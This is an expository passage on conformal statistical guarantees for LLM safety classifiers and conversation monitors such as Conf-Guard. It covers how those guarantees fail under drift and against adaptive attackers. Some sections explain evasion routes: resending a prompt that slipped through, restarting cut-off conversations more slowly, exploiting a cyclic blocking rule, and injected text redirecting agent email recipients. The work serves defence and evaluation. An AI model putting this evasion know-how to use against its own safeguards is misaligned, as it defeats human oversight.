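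This variation also makes misses slightly predictable from one another. With 99 calibration attacks and a 5% guarantee, misses behave exactly like draws from a Pólya urn that starts with 5 red balls and 95 black ones and gains one ball of the drawn color each time. The chance of a miss is 5% for the first new attack. If that attack gets through, the chance for the second rises to 5.9%, but only because the first miss is weak evidence that this calibration set produced a lenient threshold. After nine misses in 100 new attacks, the best forecast for the next one is a (5 + 9)/(100 + 100), or 7%, chance of a miss.

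### Conformal risk control

Some failures are worse than others, and a developer may want to limit the average harm rather than the number of misses. Conformal risk control allows this. The developer gives each outcome a loss between 0 and 1, for example the share of an attacker's questions that the chatbot answered. A stricter threshold must never increase the loss. The developer then picks the most lenient threshold for which

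```
(total loss on the calibration attacks + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

Adding 1 treats the new attack as the worst possible case. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the total for 99 attacks can be at most 4 under a 5% limit, so the rule is the same as before.

The bound's meaning depends on what the developer counts. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate a phone. It limits the harmful actions an agent carries out as a share of all the actions it proposes. If only 1% of proposed actions are harmful, the agent could carry out every harmful one and still stay within a 1% limit, so the limit does not cap the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that get through. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of unsafe chatbot replies, but it measures that risk with the same classifier that screens the replies, so a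 harmful reply that the classifier confidently rates as safe adds almost nothing to the measured risk.

A developer who calibrates only once may want a guarantee about the resulting threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares conformal risk control with a stronger, high-probability version, which keeps the true rate below α for all but a small share of calibration sets, such as 5%. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the true rate, instead of adding 1 to the total, and requires that bound to be below α.

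For plain misses, Vovk gives an exact rule. If the true miss rate were 5%, a safeguard would have a 3.9% chance of missing at most one of 99 calibration attacks and a 12% chance of missing at most two. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 5%, the developer can therefore accept only one miss, compared with four under the average guarantee. This requires a stricter threshold, with an average miss rate of 2%.

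The difference is larger when the promised miss rate is lower. With 999 calibration attacks and no misses, the average guarantee supports a miss rate of 0.1%, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate is higher. To promise 0.1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 2,995 attacks without a miss, in line with the 3/n rule of thumb. The high-probability version also requires the attacks to be independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

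### The cost in false alarms

These calculations use only the attacks' scores, so they don't limit how many harmless prompts the safeguard blocks. Even the safeguard from the first section that blocked requests at random could have a valid guarantee.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* shows the same problem in reverse. Its main experiments calibrated the monitors on safe exchanges, which limits false alarms but not misses. The monitors flagged nearly all the harmful exchanges in one dataset when they used a classifier trained for that dataset. They flagged less than 80% of those in conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming when they used Meta's general-purpose Llama Guard. The limit on false alarms held in both cases.

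A developer can calibrate separately on attacks and on harmless prompts, which gives one threshold low enough to limit misses and another high enough to limit false alarms. If the classifier separates the two kinds of prompt well enough, the second threshold is below the first, and any value between them meets both limits. Otherwise, the safeguard can't classify prompts that score between the thresholds and stay within both limits. Conformal prediction treats both labels as plausible for these prompts, and a developer who wants to meet both limits has to send them to a person or a better classifier.

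### Conf-Guard

*CONF-GUARD* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal calibration to conversations, where an attacker may build up to a harmful request over several turns. The method scores the conversation before showing each reply, giving low scores to likely attacks. If the score is at or below the threshold, it ends the conversation without showing the reply.

Suppose a calibration conversation has scores of 4.1, 2.0 and 2.6, and the third reply is the first harmful one. The lowest score up to that point is 2.0, so any threshold of 2.0 or higher stops the conversation in time. Taking this lowest score gives one number for each malicious conversation, and the argument from ranks applies to those numbers. The theorem guarantees a probability of at least γ, the developer's chosen target, that Conf-Guard will stop a new malicious conversation before the user sees a harmful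 reply. This guarantee holds if the conversations are exchangeable and the researchers chose the scoring method without using those conversations.

The theorem requires whole conversations to be exchangeable, not the turns within them. It therefore covers an attacker who changes tactics partway through a conversation, but not attackers who change their methods in response to the threshold.

The researchers tested Conf-Guard on six datasets, which combine three sources of attacks with two versions of the chatbot, one behaving normally and one instructed to comply with harmful requests. In one source, people wrote the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the replies. In the other two, a language model attacked a chatbot using 13 known strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in one, and GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5 in the other.

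The researchers tested 78 configurations, combining these datasets with various classifiers and letting Conf-Guard read either the replies or only the prompts. The guarantee held in all of them, apart from small dips that chance could explain. The theorem predicts this when calibration and test conversations come from the same source, so the result mainly confirms that the method works as designed. When the researchers instead tested on attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

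The guarantee also held in a test with as few as 15 calibration attacks. But with 15 attacks, Conf-Guard can guarantee a catch rate of at most 15/16, or 93.75%. To guarantee 95%, it would have to end every conversation before the first reply.

How useful the guarantee is depends on the scores. Besides a classifier's output, the researchers used the distance between a turn's text and the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations, since an unusual turn is more likely to be an attack. They chose the best combination for each dataset on separate data. These are the shares of malicious conversations that succeeded when the safeguard ended 5% of harmless ones:

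| Attacks and chatbot | Conf-Guard | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard, reading only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks, compliant | 47.2% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Human attacks, normal | 19.8% | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| Gemini, compliant | 12.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini, normal | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT, compliant | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT, normal | 3.8% | 5.8% | 1.9% |

In the last column, an attack succeeds if the chatbot answers a malicious prompt at all, whether or not the answer is harmful.

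Conf-Guard did clearly better than the best single classifier on the human attacks. With the compliant versions of Gemini and GPT, its advantage was one conversation out of 208. The human attacks were much harder to stop than those written by language models, which suggests that a developer who calibrates only on model-written attacks may set a threshold too lenient for human attackers.

The guarantee does not cover the figures in the table, because the researchers used the test results to locate the 5% point. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to fix the target beforehand. The targets at that point still indicate what a developer could promise. The highest target that any version of Conf-Guard reached at 5% false alarms was 55% for human attacks on the compliant chatbot and 97% for attacks on the compliant GPT chatbot. A developer who set a 95% target for the human attacks would have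 to end more than 5% of harmless conversations, and probably far more.

The labels add some uncertainty too. The chatbots labelled their own replies as harmful or not, and the attacking models labelled their own prompts. Three people who checked a sample agreed with these labels 95.5% of the time, so the difference between a 97% guarantee and a 99% guarantee may not mean much.

### Average and conditional promises

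A 95% guarantee can be valid even when the safeguard does badly on some kinds of attack. If the safeguard catches 99% of the attacks in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and 59% of the remaining attacks, it catches 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95% overall.

Suppose the weak tenth consists of coded prompts. The conformal guarantee still holds. As in the earlier example with languages, Kupiec's test would detect no problem, but the dynamic quantile test would easily detect the pattern in a long record.

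If all the attacks are exchangeable, so are the entries in the hit sequence, and misses shouldn't cluster in time more than they would after shuffling. A permutation test for clustering therefore also tests exchangeability, the condition behind the guarantee. Even if exchangeability holds, misses can be predictable from the type of prompt, because coded prompts can arrive in random order and still get through 41% of the time.

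Uneven coverage also occurs in practice. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a medical screening method with a 90% conformal guarantee. The guarantee held overall, but coverage was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 or over, who had the highest risk of disease.

A guarantee on the average still limits how unevenly errors can be spread across inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that with a valid 95% guarantee, at most a tenth of inputs can have less than a 50% chance of a correct result. If more than a tenth did, those inputs alone would raise the error rate above 5%. This limit is weak for a safeguard because an attacker needs only one method that works half the time.

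A developer cannot promise 95% for every single prompt without making assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why, and credits the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. For numerical forecasts, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, any method that kept this promise would have to give intervals that are infinitely long on average. Vovk also proves that, for labels, such a method would have to include every label in its set at least 95% of the time.

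For a safeguard, this means blocking at least 95% of all prompts, including harmless ones, which would make it useless. A calibration set contains few or no copies of any given new prompt. Without assumptions, the data can't rule out that the prompt is harmful and its score misleading, so the safeguard has to block it almost always. The proof applies to inputs that have no chance of occurring twice, which is close to true of long prompts. If attackers send the same prompt repeatedly, the developer could calibrate on that prompt alone.

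Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A crude way to meet it is to lower the overall error rate to 0.5%, because even if every error fell within one such group, that group's error rate would be at most 5%. They prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions, so requiring a guarantee for every possible group is too demanding even when all the groups are large.

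### Guarantees for chosen groups

A developer can get guarantees for a limited number of groups chosen beforehand. The developer divides the calibration attacks by group, calculates a separate threshold for each, and applies the threshold for the new prompt's group. Vovk proves that the guarantee then holds within each group. In the example above, coded prompts would get a stricter threshold, which would lower their miss rate to 5% on average but also block more harmless coded prompts. The threshold for plain prompts could be more lenient.

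The safeguard has to identify a prompt's group before it decides. This is easy when groups are defined by language but harder when they are defined by topic and the request is disguised. Each group also needs its own calibration attacks, at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% and at least 99 for 1%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that call tools, such as a program for sending email. Text that an attacker has planted in a web page may legitimately affect the body of an email, but it should never change the recipient. The paper therefore sets separate thresholds for different fields. In one test, a single threshold with a 10% limit let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but those included every attacked field that specified a target, such as a recipient or account. With separate thresholds, no attacked target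 field got through.

This protection reduced the number of tasks agents completed. In recorded runs on another benchmark, they completed 35.1% of tasks without any defense. When the system rejected every call it flagged, they completed 27.4% with a single threshold and 9.9% with separate thresholds. Replacing suspicious values with trusted ones, where possible, raised completion with separate thresholds to 25.2%.

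Rare groups were a problem too. Fields for passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, far too few for a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues combined them with other high-risk fields and got a 1% guarantee for the combined group. But this guarantee is again an average, here over the combined group, so the errors could all be in the credential fields.

Setting separate thresholds for small groups can make coverage less equal across groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared 12 groups defined by race and education, with a coverage target of 90%. With one threshold for all groups, average coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate thresholds raised the lowest group to 92.5% but widened the overall gap between groups, because thresholds based on few people varied too much. A safeguard with 99 calibration attacks in a group would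 have the same problem, since its real miss rate for that group could easily be 2% or 9%.

The number of groups also matters when the developer wants high-probability guarantees. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that separate guarantees for each group do not hold for all groups at once. The same problem arises when a tester tries many features. For 95% confidence across 20 groups, the Bonferroni correction requires 99.75% confidence for each one, which means the developer needs more calibration attacks or stricter thresholds.

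The developer can use the earlier tests to choose the groups. If a regression shows that coded prompts get through more often, the developer can make them a group and calibrate its threshold on fresh attacks. But the guarantee still covers only the average miss rate within each group. A developer could set thresholds that keep the miss rate at 5% in every language, while most of the misses in each language came from requests about one topic. Someone who knew a request's topic could then predict many of the misses, even though all the guarantees were valid.

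## What remains of the guarantee when the traffic changes

A conformal guarantee applies to new attacks only if they are exchangeable with the calibration attacks, and attackers keep finding new methods. Suppose a safeguard has a valid 95% guarantee, and then a tenth of all attacks come from a new kind that always gets through. The safeguard still catches 95% of the others, so its overall catch rate is

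```
0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 85.5%
```

The miss rate has almost tripled, from 5% to 14.5%, although the classifier and threshold have not changed. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies here because its condition is not met.

Statisticians have proposed several ways to keep some guarantee when traffic changes. Each replaces exchangeability with a different assumption, so a developer who uses one needs a way to check its assumption.

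### How much a change can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the example, the new kind of attack rose from 0% to 10% of the total, so the distance is 10%. Being caught is an event, so the catch rate can't fall by more than the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a short proof along these lines. The catch rate in the example therefore can't fall below 85%, and it comes within half a point of that.

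Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound, which allows the calibration attacks to come from different distributions too. If the attacks are independent, it is

```
loss of coverage ≤ 2 × (d1 + d2 + … + dn) / (n + 1)
```

where d1 is the distance between the distribution that produced the first calibration attack and the one that produces new attacks, and so on. In the example every distance is 10%, so this formula allows a loss of almost 20 points, twice as much as the simpler argument. Its advantage is that it also covers gradual drift.

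The distances can compare the classifier's scores instead of the prompts. If attackers switch to French but the classifier's scores for their prompts have the same distribution as before, the guarantee still holds even though the prompts are completely different. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Leong's score monitor also uses. This distance is often much smaller than total variation, so the bound is generally tighter.

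These bounds are hard to use as a warning because estimating the distance between old and new attacks requires a fair sample of the new ones, including those that got through. A developer who has that sample can count the misses directly.

Barber and colleagues' bound suggests handling slow drift by giving older calibration attacks less weight. Suppose a developer has 100 attacks from each of the last ten weeks, and their distance from today's attacks grows steadily from 2% for the latest week to 20% for the oldest. With equal weights, the average distance is 11% and the bound allows a loss of 22 points. If each week counts half as much as the week after it, the weighted average is 4% and the bound allows a loss of 8 points.

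The weights effectively shrink the calibration set. With equal weights, 1,000 attacks can support a promised miss rate as low as 0.1%, but with these weights they can support one no lower than 0.5%. The developer must also choose the weights without looking at the data. In a test on Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to it.

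The guarantee depends on recent attacks resembling today's. A tester can check this by calibrating on older weeks of traffic and counting missed attacks in the newest week, but the check won't help with an attack that first appears tomorrow.

### Reweighting the calibration attacks

A developer who knows how the mix of attacks has changed can correct for it directly. The earlier safeguard catches 99% of plain attacks and 59% of coded ones, so it catches 95% overall when a tenth of attacks are coded and 79% when half are.

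Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by how much more common such cases have become:

```
w(x) = probability of x now / probability of x during calibration
```

A coded attack gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a plain one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The developer then picks the most lenient threshold for which

```
weight of calibration attacks below the threshold + w(new prompt)
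-----------------------------------------------------------------  ≤  α
    weight of all calibration attacks + w(new prompt)
```

where α is the promised miss rate. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 calibration attacks, 100 of them coded, it gives 360. The threshold is therefore about as uncertain as one based on 360 equally weighted attacks.

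The guarantee is exact if three conditions hold. First, only the inputs may change, so a given prompt must be as likely to be harmful as before. Second, the weights must be correct. Third, every attack that can occur now must have been possible during calibration. The new kind of attack in the opening example violates the third condition, because its weight would be 0.1 divided by zero. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the new distribution must not depend on the calibration data, which rules out attackers who respond to the threshold.

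Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on NASA measurements of airfoil noise. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of new cases from the same distribution but only 82.2% after a shift in the inputs. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between trials. But the researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights.

### When the weights collapse

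The developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a second model to distinguish recent prompts from calibration prompts. If that model is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt a 90% probability of being recent, the prompt's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Leong used this method in the second half of the study of score monitors. The second model was a logistic regression on each safety classifier's internal representation of each prompt, which consists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. Leong kept all weights between 0.1 and 10 to prevent extreme values.

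For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two sets of prompts perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt a weight near zero, and the lower limit raised them all to 0.1. Equal weights are the same as no weights, so the method had stopped doing anything. These are the approximate coverage rates after the traffic changed, without and with weighting, for a 90% target:

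| Classifier | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83% → 99% | 40% → 79% | 59% → 61% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 37% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 18% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 77% | 19% → 20% | 47% → 53% |

All the prompts after the change were harmful, so coverage here is roughly the catch rate, counting uncertain results as caught. Only DeBERTa gained much, but not on the suffixes that targeted it.

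Some of the small gains for the other classifiers are an artefact of the weighting. Leong fixed the new prompt's weight at 1, so once the calibration weights had all fallen to 0.1, the new prompt counted as much as ten calibration prompts. This makes the threshold stricter regardless of the traffic.

The collapse is easy to overlook because the effective sample size looks ideal for the three failed classifiers, at 300 out of 300, while DeBERTa's was between 46 and 206.

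Compressing the representations to 32 numbers made perfect separation impossible. The compression used principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's 69% is its coverage without weights, so the gain over ordinary weighting is closer to 13 points than 20. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, Llama Guard's did too. Leong didn't measure the effect on coverage for the other two kinds of change.

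A control experiment suggests that overfitting is part of the cause. Leong split harmless prompts at random into two groups and trained the regression to tell them apart for Text-Moderation. It classified 94% of its training prompts correctly, but its AUROC on other prompts was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The weights partly collapsed even though there was no systematic difference between the groups.

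The coverage figures are weaker evidence than the collapse itself, as Leong acknowledges. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, and Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Leong also didn't adjust the weights for the unequal sizes of the two samples or measure how often the system was unsure. A system that is unsure about everything has 100% coverage. The rise to 88.5% therefore doesn't show that compression restores a guarantee.

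Before trusting estimated weights, a tester should check how well the second model distinguishes old from new traffic on prompts it hasn't seen, and how many weights sit at the limits. An AUROC near 1 on those prompts means that the old and new traffic barely overlap, so no weighting of the old prompts can represent the new ones.

### New mixes of known attacks

Estimating weights is easier when the new traffic is a different mix of a few known groups. If the safeguard can identify each prompt's group with certainty, the separate thresholds described earlier already solve the problem, because a guarantee that holds within every group holds for any mix of them.

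Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, deal with groups that a model can only guess. A second classifier estimates each group's share of the new cases, and the developer chooses the most lenient threshold for which

```
share1 × caught1/(n1 + 1) + share2 × caught2/(n2 + 1) + …  ≥  1 − α
```

Here n1 is the number of calibration attacks in the first group, and caught1 is how many of those the threshold would catch. Suppose there are 999 plain and 99 coded calibration attacks, and half of new attacks are coded. A threshold that catches 995 of the plain attacks and 91 of the coded ones gives 0.5 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 95.25%, just enough for a 95% guarantee.

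The method assumes that attacks within each group are the same as before and that the second classifier's estimates are good. Wang and colleagues prove the guarantee under several versions of the second assumption. If the developer adjusts the threshold separately for each prompt, the classifier's probabilities have to be accurate at every level, so 70% of the prompts it gives a 70% probability of being coded must be coded, whatever the mix. If the developer uses one threshold for a whole batch, only the classifier's average probability has to be right for each mix.

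The experiments used image classifiers and detectors that flag false statements by language models. The share of false statements detected varied widely between test mixes with the ordinary method, but stayed close to the target with the adjusted one. The experiments also tried weighting cases by similarity when the groups are unknown, but the paper has no proof for that version.

For a safeguard, the shares must be each group's share of all attacks, but the developer mostly sees the attacks that were caught. In the example where half of attacks are coded and the safeguard catches 99% of plain and 59% of coded ones, only 37% of the caught attacks are coded. A developer who estimated the mix from caught attacks would therefore set the threshold too leniently. The random audits described earlier would give a fairer estimate, and labelling the audited attacks by group would also test the second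 classifier.

A cruder solution is to calibrate a single threshold on the hardest group, provided that the threshold is also strict enough for the others. The developer then doesn't need to estimate the mix, because the guarantee holds for every mix of known groups. However, this method causes more false alarms.

### Strategies missing from the calibration set

None of this covers attacks that belong to no known group. Zhang and colleagues tested that case with Conf-Guard, the method that ends suspicious conversations. They calibrated it on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested it only on the other three, ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door, using the version of Gemini instructed to comply with harmful requests. The catch rate stayed at or above the target for most underlying classifiers. One exception was Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that reads only prompts.

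That is encouraging, but the change was fairly mild because the same language model wrote the attacks in both sets, on the same range of topics and against the same chatbot. Calibrating on model-written attacks and then evaluating on attacks written by people would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues list new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation.

Developers can run this kind of test on their own calibration sets by leaving out each known strategy in turn. If a threshold set on the remaining strategies usually holds for the one left out, the safeguard has some resistance to new strategies, though this doesn't prove that the threshold will hold for the next one someone invents.

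*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a support ticket. The aim was for at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. On data that differed from the calibration data, conformal prediction sets exceeded that limit in 9–14 of 27 tests. A learned risk score, with a threshold certified at 90% confidence, exceeded it in 3–5. Even on unchanged data, that certification would allow almost three failures in 27 tests on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prediction sets, which guarantee how often the set includes the right answer, not how often the model is right when it answers.

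### Moving the threshold after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the cases change. Their method adjusts the threshold after every outcome. The developer starts with the promised miss rate α and keeps a working rate a, which replaces α when setting the threshold. After each harmful case,

```
new a = a + γ × (α − miss)
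```

where a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0. The step size γ is a small number, such as the 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used. With a promised rate of 5%, each miss lowers a by 0.00475 and makes the safeguard stricter, while each catch raises it by 0.00025. It takes 19 catches to cancel one miss, so the two balance when exactly 5% of attacks get through.

The proof only requires adding up the updates. After T harmful cases,

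```
final a    = starting a + γ × (α × T − misses)
misses / T = α + (starting a − final a) / (γ × T)
```

If the working rate a falls below 0, the safeguard blocks everything, so the next attack is caught and the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the safeguard blocks nothing, so the next attack is missed and the rate falls. Since no step is larger than γ, the rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the average miss rate approaches α.

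With a starting rate of 5% and a step of 0.005, the number of misses is at most 5% of the cases plus (0.05 + 0.005)/0.005 = 11, however the attacks change.

The method can block many harmless prompts. Suppose every attack is now of a new kind that scores below all the calibration attacks. The first 11 get through and push a below zero. The safeguard then blocks every prompt until it has caught enough attacks to raise a back to zero. At that point one more attack gets through, and the safeguard blocks every prompt until it has caught 19 more. The miss rate settles at 5% because the safeguard is blocking every prompt most of the time.

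The opposite problem arises when attacks are easy to catch. The working rate keeps rising and the threshold keeps loosening until 5% of attacks get through. A developer who promised only a maximum miss rate could cap the working rate, a, at its starting value, and the limit of 11 excess misses would still hold.

Even when the method works well, it guarantees only unconditional coverage, meaning coverage on average over the long run. Misses can still come in bursts, like the first 11 here. A larger step makes the threshold adapt faster but also swing more. Gibbs and Candès later bounded the error over shorter periods in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), without needing to know the size of the change in advance.

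They tested the original adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a 90% target. An ordinary fixed target failed badly at times for four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% over two-year periods for all 12.

A safeguard's misses, unlike volatility, are not public the same day. The proof depends only on the full sequence of outcomes, as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out, so the developer needs to know about every miss. If reviewers find only one miss in five but record every catch, the method will hold the recorded miss rate at 5% while the true rate settles at about 21%. The guarantee therefore assumes complete labels, an assumption the developer can check by auditing a random sample of the traffic that passed.

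### Learning from a few labels

The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) needs true labels for only a small random share of cases. For each prompt, it either produces a set of plausible labels or gets the true label from a person or stronger model. It receives no feedback on whether the sets it produced contained the true label.

The method chooses between a fixed list of thresholds. Each time it requests a label, it can work out how every threshold on the list would have done on that prompt. It scales up what it learns to make up for the prompts it didn't check, much as auditors do with sampled traffic. For the other prompts it picks a threshold at random, favoring those with the best estimated record. If there are M thresholds and T prompts, then

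```
expected coverage ≥ β − (2 × √(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)
```

where β is a target that the developer chooses. The share of prompts that need a label is 1/T^(1/3), or about 5% for the datasets in the study.

The researchers tested it on WildGuardMix, which contains both plain prompts and adversarial rewrites. A small classifier had to label each prompt as safe or as one of 13 types of risk. They trained it only on plain prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on the rewrites. Coverage stayed above the bound, but the bound was low. These are the results on the 6,404 rewrites with β set to 75%, with the guaranteed figures worked out from the formula:

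| Thresholds on the list | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 77.6% | 5.75 of 14 |
| 64 | 48% | 72.1% | 2.99 of 14 |

Skalse and colleagues' method achieved its coverage by giving vaguer answers. A set containing "safe" and two types of risk doesn't settle whether to block the prompt, so a person or another system has to decide. Gibbs and Candès' method, which received a label after every prompt, gave smaller sets with similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues considered the difference surprisingly small, given that their method received about a twentieth of the labels.

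A strong guarantee would take far more data. Even with β at its maximum of 100% and only eight thresholds, the formula reaches 95% only at about 470,000 prompts. The guarantee also averages over harmless and harmful prompts, so it does not limit the miss rate. To limit that rate, a developer would need to apply the method to attacks alone, which requires knowing which prompts are attacks.

Instead of exchangeability, the method assumes that the requests for labels are random, that the labels are correct, and that the sequence of prompts is fixed in advance. The developer controls the randomness and can have a second person check some of the labels. The third assumption allows an attacker to write the prompts, even one who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but not to change later prompts after seeing which ones got through. A tester can look for such changes by checking whether new attacks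 resemble those the classifier recently missed more than those it recently caught.

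## What remains of the guarantee when attackers adapt

Ordinary drift changes the traffic without regard to the safeguard. An attacker, however, can study the threshold after the developer sets it and choose prompts because they get past it. Split conformal prediction assumes that the next attack will be statistically like the calibration attacks, but an attacker who can adapt to the threshold has no reason to send one like that.

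### Searching for one prompt that works

Suppose a safeguard lets through 1% of attacks like those in its calibration set. If an attacker keeps rewriting a harmful request, and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the first success takes 100 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success is 63% within 100 attempts and 95% within 300.

Say that attempt 100 succeeds, and the attacker sends the same prompt 900 more times. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold gives the same verdict each time:

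| Attempts | Misses | Chance of a miss, given what the developer knows | Chance of a miss, given what the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 1%, until a reviewer finds the first miss | 100% |

Only one of the attacker's 100 different prompts gets through, at attempt 100, but the attacker then repeats it, and the safeguard misses 901 of 1,000 attempts. The guarantee covers the first 100 attempts but stops applying at attempt 101, because the attacker chose that prompt after seeing attempt 100 succeed. The bounds for drift don't help either, because the total variation distance between a varied set of calibration attacks and endless copies of one prompt is close to 100%. At that distance, the bounds allow the catch rate to fall to zero.

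Nobody could have predicted the first miss, but the attacker could predict all the later ones, and so could a developer who had read attempt 100 as soon as it happened.

A low miss rate still offers some protection if the developer penalizes blocked attempts. If the developer bans an account after three blocked prompts, the attacker in this example needs about 34 accounts on average, or about 330 at a miss rate of 0.1%. But these figures assume that the attacker learns nothing from being blocked. An attacker who can tell which wordings nearly got through will need fewer attempts, and one with a copy of the classifier can test prompts without sending any to the developer.

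### A fixed pool of attackers

Zhang and colleagues make the best case for the guarantee in their defense of Conf-Guard. Their theorem needs only whole conversations to be exchangeable. They describe a realistic scenario in which someone picks an attacker at random from a finite pool for each malicious conversation and asks them to do their best, adapting as they go. They suggest that a developer could build a calibration set the same way, by hiring randomly selected red teams.

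This is a good answer to the objection that attackers adapt during a conversation. If determined attackers succeed in 5% of the calibration conversations, that figure already includes their adaptation. But the guarantee also requires that what an attacker does in one conversation not depend on how earlier conversations went, and this can fail in two obvious ways.

Attackers may learn from each other. Suppose that five of the 100 people in a pool know a trick that always works, and the other 95 never succeed. A random conversation then succeeds 5% of the time. If one of the five posts the trick on a forum and 40 of the other 95 adopt it, the success rate rises to 45%. People are still picked at random from the same pool, but new conversations no longer resemble the calibration ones.

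Attackers may also learn from the threshold. Zhang and colleagues applied many thresholds to the same recorded conversations, so no attacker in their study was cut off and then tried again with a better plan. In real use, an attacker whose conversation ends at the fourth message learns that the fourth message went too far. They can then open a new conversation and approach the subject more slowly.

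A developer could address this second problem by counting everything one attacker does, over perhaps 50 conversations, as a single case. The guarantee would then be that at most 5% of attackers ever succeed. However, the developer couldn't use a recording of such a campaign to choose a threshold, because the attacker would have behaved differently if the safeguard had stopped them at a different point. The developer would have to fix the threshold first and then test the safeguard at that threshold. If 59 attackers, drawn at random and working separately, all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the pool would succeed, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. If one succeeds, the developer needs 93 attackers in total to support the same claim.

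That test would be expensive, but it would measure what a developer facing persistent attackers needs to know. It still wouldn't cover attackers who share their discoveries or are more skilled than anyone in the pool.

### Promises that hold for any sequence

Some guarantees hold however attackers behave. For example, Gibbs and Candès' adaptive method keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even if the attacker reacts to every outcome. But this guarantee is weak because it covers only the long-run average.

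A safeguard could block everything for 19 harmful cases in a row and then block nothing for the twentieth. It would meet a 5% target for missed cases exactly, whatever the attacker sends, and every miss would be predictable. An attacker who knows the rule could send 19 crude requests they don't care about and then the one they do, and the developer's promise would still hold.

The standard tests are poor at detecting this rule. Over 500 cases, Kupiec's statistic is zero. Christoffersen's independence statistic is 2.5, below the cut-off of 3.84, because the test uses only the previous case and two misses in a row would be rare even if misses were independent. A regression that included each case's position in the cycle of 20 would predict every outcome.

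Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, describe a strategy of this kind and call it "cheating". It can also arise unintentionally. They gave Gibbs and Candès' method 20 years of stock returns, sorted by how badly the forecasts fitted them instead of by date. On most days the method produced the widest possible interval, which is comparable to a safeguard blocking everything.

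Their remedy is to require the right miss rate in many parts of the record at once. They divide the possible thresholds into ranges, and the user chooses groups of cases, which may overlap. In terms of a safeguard, the requirement for every group and every range of thresholds is

```
| miss rate − α |  ≤  a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√n
```

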